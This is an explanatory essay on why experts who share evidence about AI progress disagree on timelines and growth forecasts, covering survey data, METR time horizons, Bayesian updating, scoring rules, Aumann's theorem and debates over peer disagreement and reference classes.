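# Why experts with shared evidence adopt different confidence levels about AI progress

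## What is disputed and how confidence is measured

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, usually with a probability or a range of years. Computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers and professional forecasters all make them. Most of these people read the same papers and follow the same benchmark results, but their forecasts differ by decades.

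Two forecasts from 2026 show the spread. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a survey from April and May. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work, will exist before 2100. If it does, the median arrival year was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists with a verified record of exceptional accuracy on mostly short-range questions, gave a median of 2047. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, gave a much earlier date. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately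 slows development by much.

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different milestones. The Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Strictly, panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, once an AI company would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A system could pass that test and still be a poor lawyer, so the 23-year gap between the forecasts does not measure the disagreement.

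Still, a large gap remains. Lifland and colleagues also put a 35–65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, a standard close to the panel's. Someone who held the panel's median views would give AGI only a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Timing may explain part of the gap, since the November forecasters had seen evidence that did not exist in the spring.

### Three things called confidence

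A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 100%. People use "confident" to describe a high credence, a narrow range of estimates, or a firm manner, and they easily switch between these meanings when arguing about AI.

When a forecast is a quantity or a date, the width of its range shows how confident the forecaster is. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software tasks that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the median guess was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Cotra therefore gave a 60% chance to the range from about 15 to 40 hours. Someone who also guessed 24 hours but gave a 60% range of 22 to 26 would be far more confident. This would be overprecision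 if that person did not know enough to justify so narrow a range.

The confidence an expert's wording conveys may not match the probability they assign. One expert on the Institute's panel wrote, "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged", which could fit a credence of 1% or 15%. In the headline of its November post, the AI Futures Project says the intelligence explosion looks set for 2027 after all, but in the text it calls one milestone "likely" and gives the more demanding one roughly even odds.

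A forecaster with a wide range can also sound more alarmed than one with an earlier median. For example, one forecaster might have a median of 2050 but leave a 10% chance for AGI before 2030, while another has a median of 2042 and is sure it will come between 2038 and 2046. The second expects AGI sooner, but the first has more reason to prepare for it this decade because they are less certain when it will come.

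### How evidence should move a credence

Probability theory has a standard rule for changing a credence in the light of evidence, Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how strongly a person believed a claim before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds express how strongly they should believe it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

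Suppose two birdwatchers, Anna and Ben, want to know whether a golden oriole is living in a wood. They walk through it for an hour and both hear what sounds like an oriole's call. They would hear this call on 60% of such walks if an oriole were there and on 6% if none were, because starlings imitate it, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Anna saw orioles in this wood last summer and began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, so she should now be at 10 to 1, about 91%. Ben knows of no sightings in the county for years and began at 2%, or 1 to 49, so he should now be at 10 to 49, about 17%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 48 to 74 percentage points.

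More walks would bring their confidence levels closer. If a second and third walk gave the same result, with different starlings around each time, Anna would reach 99.9% and Ben 95%. But if one skilled starling made all three calls, the second and third would add almost no evidence.

Now suppose Ben thinks the local starlings mimic orioles so well that he would hear the call on 30% of walks even with no oriole present. His likelihood ratio is then 2. Hearing the call on one walk raises his probability from 2% to about 4%, and hearing it on three walks raises it only to 14%. The birdwatchers now disagree about how strongly the call indicates an oriole, as well as having different starting probabilities, and hearing it together does not resolve that.

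### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability estimate was reasonable. If someone gives an event a 17% chance and it happens, the estimate was not necessarily a mistake. Many forecasts together can show calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% occur.

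Crowds do fairly well on this test. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers examined about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Collective forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. These results are for pooled forecasts, and an individual expert may do much worse.

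A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Announcing the local average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, penalizes uninformative forecasts as well as miscalibrated ones. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while answering 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25.

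The score also gives people a reason to state what they really think. If someone's true credence is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster's choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. A person who believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive therefore adds 0.04 to the expected penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

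None of this can yet settle the argument about AGI, because AGI is a single event that may be decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters have to rely on questions that resolve sooner, and those questions need a measurable outcome.

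### METR's time horizon

The measure they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and where Cotra now works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes 50% of the time. The leading models then had a horizon of around 110 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

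METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (For some tasks it has to fall back on estimates.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its basic form is

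P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the probability is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter; with β = 1 it would be a quarter of the 50% figure.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, but people misread it as how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than an employee who knows the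 code.

Horizons also vary with the type of task. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart can therefore hide changes in how fast AI ability is improving.

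By 2026 the best models were also becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. Cotra reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR began to warn that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Anyone who extrapolates from the chart has to decide which of these findings to project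 forward.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, the panel behind the 2050 figure, is the best source on how much experts disagree. Its first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions.

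The Institute sends out five or six questions roughly every month and plans to continue for at least three years, repeating some of them. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. When no outside fact can resolve a question, the Institute uses the panel's own later opinion. Because of this, it misdescribed one early result, which it later corrected.

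The people who accepted the invitation differed somewhat from the full group of invitees. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of invitees. Reweighting the answers to correct for this did not change the main results. The four professions gave similar forecasts, and the small differences between them were rarely statistically significant. The disagreement is therefore mainly within each profession rather than between, for example, economists and engineers.

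To see how deep it runs, Murphy and colleagues asked for ranges. On many questions each expert gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The researchers fit a distribution to each person's answers, pool the distributions and split the variance of the pool in two:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The variance in a group's forecasts comes partly from each person's own uncertainty and partly from disagreement between people. If one forecaster expects 10, another expects 30, and each has a standard deviation of 10, each source contributes 100. Across all LEAP questions with ranges, the split was 49% own uncertainty and 51% disagreement.

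On one question, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave medians of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. The typical expert's own middle range was 9% to 28%, which covers nearly the same span as the disagreement between those two groups. Many of these experts would therefore have to admit, if pressed, that the estimates they disagree with are quite possible.

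The even split depends on people giving ranges that reflect their actual uncertainty. In the toy example, if both forecasters shrank their standard deviations to 5 without learning anything new, the share attributed to disagreement would rise from 50% to 80%, so overprecision makes experts look more divided than they should. The calculation also assumes a shape for each person's distribution beyond the percentiles they gave, and it cannot show why the means differ.

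### What "shared evidence" can mean

In its weakest sense, sharing evidence means having access to the same public facts. LEAP goes a little further by showing every panelist the same background material and past figures with each question. Even so, one expert saw nothing in the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years, while another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. Shared information can also be wrong. Panelists forecasting AI-assisted work hours all saw a starting figure of 2%, which came from an early draft of a paper whose later version implies about 4%.

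People can also share arguments, which takes more effort. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree on methods and look for what would change their minds. It brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. If participants still disagree after such a study, the reason can't be that they never heard the other side's arguments.

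For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave METR rare private access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and even with full access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite unsure how to put it together.

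Sarma and colleagues make a similar observation about the field at large. Differing definitions explain some of the disagreement, they write, but people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. (Language models drafted most of that report, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.)

There are five main explanations for these differences in confidence, and several can be true at once. People may start from different priors, so the same evidence leaves them with different beliefs. They may use different base rates because they compare AI with different past cases or extend different trends. Some may be more willing than others to commit to a prediction, so they give a more extreme probability or a narrower range from a similar reading of the evidence. They may be answering different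 questions, because they use words like AGI for different milestones. Or they may actually disagree about how AI and the economy work, for instance about whether progress on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to tasks that need judgment.

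## The view that experts start from different prior beliefs

The simplest of the five explanations is that experts disagree after seeing the evidence because they disagreed before seeing it. The fullest recent defense of this view is *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?*, an essay published in Asterisk Magazine in August 2026. It is evidently by the economist Matt Clancy, since its writer recalls taking part as a skeptic in a dialogue that the magazine ran in 2023. That dialogue was Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?*, and Clancy told newsletter readers in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that "I'm the skeptic".

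Clancy describes a similar disagreement about economic growth after AGI. Almost all economists expect AI to add less than three percentage points to annual growth. AI insiders, whom Clancy calls technologists, expect much more, in some cases 30%. Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu argued about this for months in a shared document. Three years later, Clancy finds the two camps still making the same arguments about bottlenecks, the slow spread of new technology and the limits of intelligence.

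Clancy's explanation in Asterisk Magazine is that "Our arguments are weak." A weak argument has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change anyone's beliefs. Clancy's example is a 2026 paper by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who model an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including invention. Under some of their assumptions, growth passes 20% a year and keeps rising, and under others it continues as usual. Whether readers come away expecting explosive growth therefore depends on which assumptions they already find plausible.

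Clancy admits that the explanation risks being circular. If a strong argument is one that changes minds, then any argument that fails to change minds is weak by definition. But stubborn people ignoring strong arguments would produce the same stalemate, so Clancy examines the arguments themselves as well as their effect.

In Clancy's account, the starting beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI. Differences between professions don't seem to be the main influence, because economists and computer scientists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly don't give clearly different forecasts. If they were, we would expect a clear gap between, for example, economists who have watched celebrated technologies each add a fraction of a point to growth and engineers who have spent a decade watching systems do what colleagues had called impossible. The economist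 Tom Cunningham compiled the growth forecasts that Clancy cites, mostly from documents that argue for them at length, and people who publish such documents may hold stronger views than their colleagues. Clancy's account could still be right if the relevant experience varies as much among economists as it does between economists and engineers, but it would then be much harder to test.

### Equal updating from unequal starting points

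Suppose two experts are considering the claim that AI will one day make the economy grow ten times faster than it does now. The first gives it a probability of 1% and the second 25%. A new result appears, and both give it a likelihood ratio of 3. The first expert's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, which is a probability of 2.9%. The second's rise from 1:3 to 3:3, which is 50%. The gap between them has grown from 24 percentage points to 47, although both updated correctly. To move from 1% to 50%, the first expert would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99.

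More results of the same strength, each independent of the others, would have these effects:

| Results seen | Combined likelihood ratio | First expert | Second expert | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 25% | 24 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.9% | 50% | 47 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.3% | 75% | 67 |
| 3 | 27 | 21% | 90% | 69 |
| 4 | 81 | 45% | 96% | 51 |
| 5 | 243 | 71% | 98.8% | 28 |
| 6 | 729 | 88% | 99.6% | 12 |
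| 7 | 2,187 | 96% | 99.9% | 4 |

An observer who stopped watching after the third result would conclude that the evidence was driving the two experts apart, but after four more results they nearly agree. The second expert's odds remain 33 times the first's throughout. If the evidence had pointed the other way, with a ratio of one third, the first result would have narrowed the gap between their probabilities to about 10 points.

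The effect of a likelihood ratio of 3 would be easy to notice, since it doubles the second expert's credence. But Clancy complains that hardly anyone moves at all, and the arguments would have to be much weaker to produce so little change. With a ratio of 1.1, the second expert would go from 25% to 27% and the first from 1% to 1.1%.

Different priors don't fully explain Clancy's own main example, a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster's probability of growth above 15% in some year this century fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%. If both groups had given the arguments equal weight, the experts' median should have fallen to about 14%. Group medians are a crude guide to what individuals thought, but these suggest that the groups disagreed about the strength of the arguments as well as having different priors.

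### Aumann's agreement theorem

Even if both experts update correctly, their starting credences may be unreasonable, and they may have reason to revise their views once each learns what the other thinks. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two have quite different information.

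Two people's credences are common knowledge when each person knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. They meet this condition if they tell each other their credences and trust each other.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let P be the set of all possible situations that the pair's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's private information divides P into separate parts, P₁, P₂ and so on, and narrows things down to one of them. The first person's credence in the claim A must be the same number, q₁, in every part, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. Writing p for the shared prior, this means that p(A and Pⱼ) = q₁ × p(Pⱼ) for each part. Adding up the parts gives

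p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P)

so q₁ is the probability of A given P. The same reasoning applied to the second person makes q₂ the probability of A given P. The two share a prior, so there is only one such probability, and q₁ = q₂.

Aumann also gave an example with four equally likely possibilities to show that knowing each other's credences isn't enough to guarantee agreement. In a version with cards, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is a 1 or a 4. Clara learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). David learns only whether it is a 4. Each knows what kind of information the other gets.

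The card is a 1. Clara learns that it is low and gives the claim 50%. David learns that it is not a 4 and gives the claim one third. Clara can work out David's credence, because a low card can't be a 4. David can work out Clara's, because it would be 50% whichever card came up. So each knows the other's credence, yet their credences still differ. But David thinks the card might be a 3, and if it were, Clara would not know whether David's credence was one third or 100%, so the credences are not common knowledge.

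A short conversation removes the disagreement. David says "one third", so Clara learns that the card is not a 4. If the card were a 3, Clara's credence would now fall to zero, but she says "still 50%", so David rules out the 3 and also moves to 50%. Their stated credences alone revealed enough about what each had learned for them to reach agreement.

In Clancy's account, the experts' starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, so they are credences that already reflect a great deal of information rather than priors in Aumann's sense. If the economist and the technologist differ only because they have had different experiences, then each one's estimate (1% for the economist, 25% for the technologist) is evidence for the other. Under Aumann's conditions, exchanging estimates should bring them to agreement, even if neither can put the underlying experience into words.

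Another of Aumann's examples suggests why this is hard in practice. Two people start with no idea how biased a coin is, and each privately watches some tosses. One sees three heads and a tail and gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads. The other sees one head and three tails and gives it one third. If they exchanged these estimates and each knew that the other had seen four tosses, both would move to one half. But a person who had seen only one toss, a tail, would also say one third. Someone who doesn't know how many tosses the other person saw may therefore stay closer to their own estimate. Aumann's theorem implies that repeated exchanges would still end in agreement, provided the two also share a prior about how many tosses each was likely to see. Experts on AI have no such shared prior about how much relevant experience a colleague's estimate is based on.

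### Whether persistent disagreement is honest

Drawing on this work, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, call a disagreement honest if the people involved respect each other's abilities and take each stated opinion as a best estimate of the truth. In their example, John and Mary look out of nearby windows and see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary has no good reason to trust her own glimpse over John's simply because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, both should lean toward her estimate.

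One consequence is easy to check in real arguments. Suppose John says that the car is six years old and Mary then says three. If John uses all the information in Mary's answer, Mary can't predict whether his next estimate will be above or below three. In real arguments, people can usually predict correctly that the other person's next estimate will stay on the same side of their own. Anyone who follows the AI debate can make the same sort of prediction about the next growth forecasts from Clancy and a technologist.

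Aumann's proof rests on further assumptions. For example, it must be common knowledge between the two people what their shared prior is, that both update by Bayes' rule, and that they update only on true information. If any of these assumptions fails, people with the same prior can sometimes knowingly disagree. Cowen and Hanson reply that small failures cause only small disagreements. If two people each see a slight chance that the other is lying or misheard, their estimates can differ slightly. Even biased people should agree if some part of each person's mind treats the rest as a source of flawed reports and corrects for it, as a chief executive might correct for unreliable staff. Cowen and Hanson say that only the common prior assumption makes a big difference.

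Cowen and Hanson are skeptical that differences in priors can justify most disagreement. Suppose John and Mary got different priors from their genes, upbringing and chance. If Mary thinks she could just as easily have ended up with John's, she seems to have little reason to prefer her own. Someone who discovered that a memory error had changed a long-held belief would want to correct it, and Cowen and Hanson ask why anyone should be more tolerant of the accidents behind their earliest beliefs. They also point out that human DNA has too few bits to encode detailed opinions on everything people argue about, and nobody is born with a view on AI and economic growth.

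People may tend from early on to think that they reason better than others. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Combined with random influences, such as a person's mood or the way they first heard about a topic, this one belief could produce endless disagreements. People readily criticize this belief in others, so Cowen and Hanson tentatively call typical disagreements dishonest. They mean that people break a standard they hold others to, usually without noticing, not that anyone is lying.

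This charge applies best to AI experts who discount an equally informed colleague and can't say why. Others may have a specific reason. An economist may discount a technologist's forecast because the technologist has a financial stake in AI, and a technologist may think that the economist has barely used the latest systems. Evidence could support or undermine these claims about reliability.

The assumption of a common prior is also open to challenge. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against this, since people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because people can respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic biases.

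### Whether the same evidence permits different credences

Philosophers call the thesis that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in a given claim uniqueness, and the view that it sometimes supports more than one permissivism. If uniqueness is true and our two experts share all their evidence, at least one of them has misjudged it.

In a 2005 paper, "Epistemic Permissiveness", the philosopher Roger White argued against permissivism with a thought experiment about a pill. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent. The juror could then skip weighing the evidence and take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random, and the evidence would permit whichever belief resulted. Since this is clearly no way to find out the truth, White concluded that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

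Miriam Schoenfield answered in 2014 that people weigh evidence by their own standards, meaning their general ways of forming beliefs from evidence, and that each person thinks their own standards are the most likely to lead to the truth. A juror with such standards has good reason to use them instead of the pill, while accepting that another juror might reasonably use different ones. On this view, an economist who realizes "I would have been a technologist if I had studied computer science" need not lose confidence, as long as both sets of standards are reasonable. Cowen and Hanson's argument about the accidental origins of priors suggests the opposite. Schoenfield's reply is most plausible when neither side has made a mistake, but whether either has is usually part of the dispute.

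Thomas Kelly, another defender of permissivism, argued that if one careful person is 70% confident of an election result and another is 72% confident, it seems excessive to insist that at least one of them is being unreasonable. He also took up William James's idea that people aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and may reasonably weigh these aims differently. A bolder person will then believe something on evidence that leaves a more cautious person undecided. This argument works better for plain belief than for probabilities, because under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, neither boldness nor caution is a reason to report anything other than one's actual credence.

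Kelly's example involves a gap of two points, and the experts in our calculation are 24 points apart. But large gaps can also arise without anyone reasoning badly when people have little evidence. Suppose someone knows only that the fastest the economy will ever grow is between 2% and 30% a year. If they treat every growth rate in that range as equally likely, they give a 54% chance to growth above 15%. They could equally consider how long the economy takes to double, which is about 35 years at 2% growth and under three years at 30%. If they treat every doubling time in that range as equally likely, the chance of growth above 15% falls to about 7%. Both are attempts to assume nothing, and neither is obviously right.

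Believers in uniqueness can reply that real experts know far more than this, and that the extra knowledge rules out most starting points. This reply is convincing for questions with a long history of similar cases, such as next month's unemployment rate, but much less so for the effects of a technology that doesn't yet exist.

### How much weight a peer's opinion deserves

Even if both experts reasoned well from reasonable priors, each now knows that an equally capable person disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of disagreement with two siblings who are equally honest and have equally good memories. One remembers that the piano in their childhood home was in the living room, and the other thinks it was in the den. Philosophers call such people peers because they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it.

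In influential 2007 papers, Adam Elga and David Christensen argued that you should give a peer's opinion about as much weight as your own. In Elga's view, always favoring your own opinion has an absurd consequence. After a hundred disagreements with a peer, you could conclude that you had usually been right, and were therefore the better judge, without checking a single answer.

For the experts at 1% and 25%, equal weight suggests meeting somewhere in the middle, but the result depends on how they average. The plain average is 13%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 5.5%. The plain average also has the awkward property that its result depends on whether the experts average before or after updating on new evidence. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, they end at 31% by averaging first and 26% by updating first. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives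 15% in either order.

Kelly has also been a leading critic of the equal-weight view. Suppose the evidence supports 25%, and the second expert reached that figure by careful reasoning while the first made a mistake. If both must move to 13%, the quality of the second expert's reasoning makes no difference. Kelly holds that the original evidence still matters after the experts learn that they disagree, so the one who judged it well should move less. But the expert who made the mistake probably feels just as careful as the other, so Christensen wants each side to judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the reasoning in dispute.

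Christensen also allowed for exceptions. Suppose two friends who are usually equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. If one gets $43 and the other $45, both should become less sure. If one gets $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably assume that the first has made a mistake. The panelist who called a scenario of rapid AI progress "unhinged" seems to think it is as clearly wrong as the $450 answer. But both friends can see the total on the bill, whereas people who expect 30% growth don't accept that any such limit applies.

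Elga thought that equal weight rarely applies to large, tangled disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral questions, so neither has much reason to regard the other as a peer on the subject. Similarly, an economist and a technologist who disagree about AI may also disagree about how far to trust trend lines, how much benchmark scores mean and how quickly companies can reorganize. Once they set all of that aside, they have little left to judge each other's reliability by. A long record of resolved forecasts would help a great deal, but nobody has one for AGI.

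### When evidence outweighs priors

A natural objection to this explanation is that priors shouldn't matter for long. In the table above, the gap between two experts shrinks to four points after seven results, and with more results it would nearly disappear. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind, known as the merging of opinions.

Imagine two people who watch the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule. P and Q are the probabilities that each of them gives to everything that might happen in the series. Suppose that neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Then each can be certain in advance that

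the largest value of |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)| → 0 as n → ∞

where A ranges over all future events in the series. Given enough shared observations, in other words, they will come to make nearly the same predictions about everything still to come.

The condition about zero probabilities matters because Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio. Someone who gives explosive growth a probability of exactly 0% starts with odds of zero, and no evidence can raise them. Few experts would claim such certainty if pressed, so this condition is probably not the main obstacle.

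Time is a much bigger obstacle to agreement, since Blackwell and Dubins's result puts no limit on how long agreement takes. The experts in the table agreed after seven results because each result was three times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. Evidence about the distant future is rarely that informative. For example, someone who expects explosive growth in the 2060s and someone who expects none may predict almost the same growth figures for 2027. If each year's figure were 55% likely on one hypothesis and 50% likely on the other, the likelihood ratio would be 1.1, and the two experts would need 79 such figures, all favoring the same hypothesis, to come within five percentage points of each other.

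AI provides some faster feedback, because new models and benchmark results appear every month. But many of these come from a few companies using similar methods, so they are not independent evidence. They also mostly show what AI systems can do, and are weaker evidence about what happens to the economy afterwards.

The two birdwatchers show another limit. Suppose Ben thinks that starlings make the oriole's call on 60% of walks even when there is no oriole, while Anna still thinks they make it on 6%. After a hundred walks with about sixty calls, both will expect to hear the call on 60% of future walks, but Anna will be practically certain that there is an oriole and Ben will still give it a 2% chance. Only a sighting would settle their disagreement. Two AI experts could likewise come to agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree completely about whether high scores mean that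 AGI is near.

So the merging result gives little reason to expect AI experts to have converged by now. It does suggest that they should converge fastest on questions that resolve often and clearly, and that priors should matter most for questions about the second half of the century.

### Priors and unexamined reasons

Saying "we just have different priors" can also be a polite way to end a conversation. People use the word "priors" loosely, often for opinions they have reasons for and could defend. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* lists ten "AI priors", which it describes as "a collection of assumptions, mental models, and values-based opinions". One is that technology companies are unlikely to put the needs of the world's roughly 500 million smallholder farmers first, because data about them is hard to gather and serving them makes little money. The writer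 adds that this could be wrong if a self-improving AI found a way to collect the data remotely. The writer supports this view with an argument, and calling it a prior could discourage others from examining that argument, although the writer's aim is to get to the crux of disagreements faster.

Several writers think reasons like these explain the dispute over growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes it largely to economists' belief in "weak links", steps in production that limit output however much the other steps improve. Coey illustrates the belief with the same Jones and Tonetti paper that Clancy uses to show how little the models settle. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, a May 2026 commentary from AI Frontiers, attributes the range in forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth, from 0.1% to 30%, to three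 assumptions that people can already test.

The skepticism of the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, is especially hard to explain by initial doubts about AI. They think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. But they still consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, because of how economies turn new capabilities into output.

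A position like theirs would explain why progress in AI need not bring the camps together. Suppose both experts give a 50% chance to AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first thinks such AI would have a 2% chance of leading to explosive growth, and the second thinks 50%. Multiplying gives their original credences of 1% and 25%. If such AI then arrives, their credences rise to 2% and 50%. The gap doubles because of a specific disagreement about economics that they could have identified at the start.

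A fairly simple way to test whether experts differ in their priors is to ask each of them how probable some future observation would be if the disputed claim were true, and how probable if it were false. If they give similar answers and still disagree about the claim, they have different priors. If their answers differ, they disagree about how the world works or what the evidence means, which gives them something specific to discuss.

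Clancy could reply that the first expert's 2% and the second's 50% are still starting beliefs if neither expert can give a decisive argument for the number. That is fair, since every chain of reasons ends eventually, but the chain is often longer than people expect. Many economists who think bottlenecks will hold back growth point to electricity or computers, which transformed daily life without making growth explode. Technologists can answer that those inventions did not invent things themselves. The two groups are then arguing about which past cases AI resembles.

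## The view that experts choose different base rates and trends

An expert who compares AI with electricity will probably expect slower change than one who compares it with the Industrial Revolution. Each has chosen a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with the new one. The class supplies a base rate, which is how often some outcome occurred in those cases. Experts who know the same facts but choose different classes can start their forecasts from very different numbers.

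The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with made-up figures. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. His chance of benefiting from a move to Madeira is 10% based on the figures for English people, but 90% based on those for people with tuberculosis. Figures for English people with tuberculosis would help, but perhaps nobody has collected them, and Smith's age, occupation and medical history could also matter.

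Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which is roughly how life insurers work. But narrower classes contain fewer cases, and a class that matches Smith in every respect contains only Smith. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies doesn't avoid the problem, because a reasonable degree of belief also depends on which facts about Smith one takes into account.

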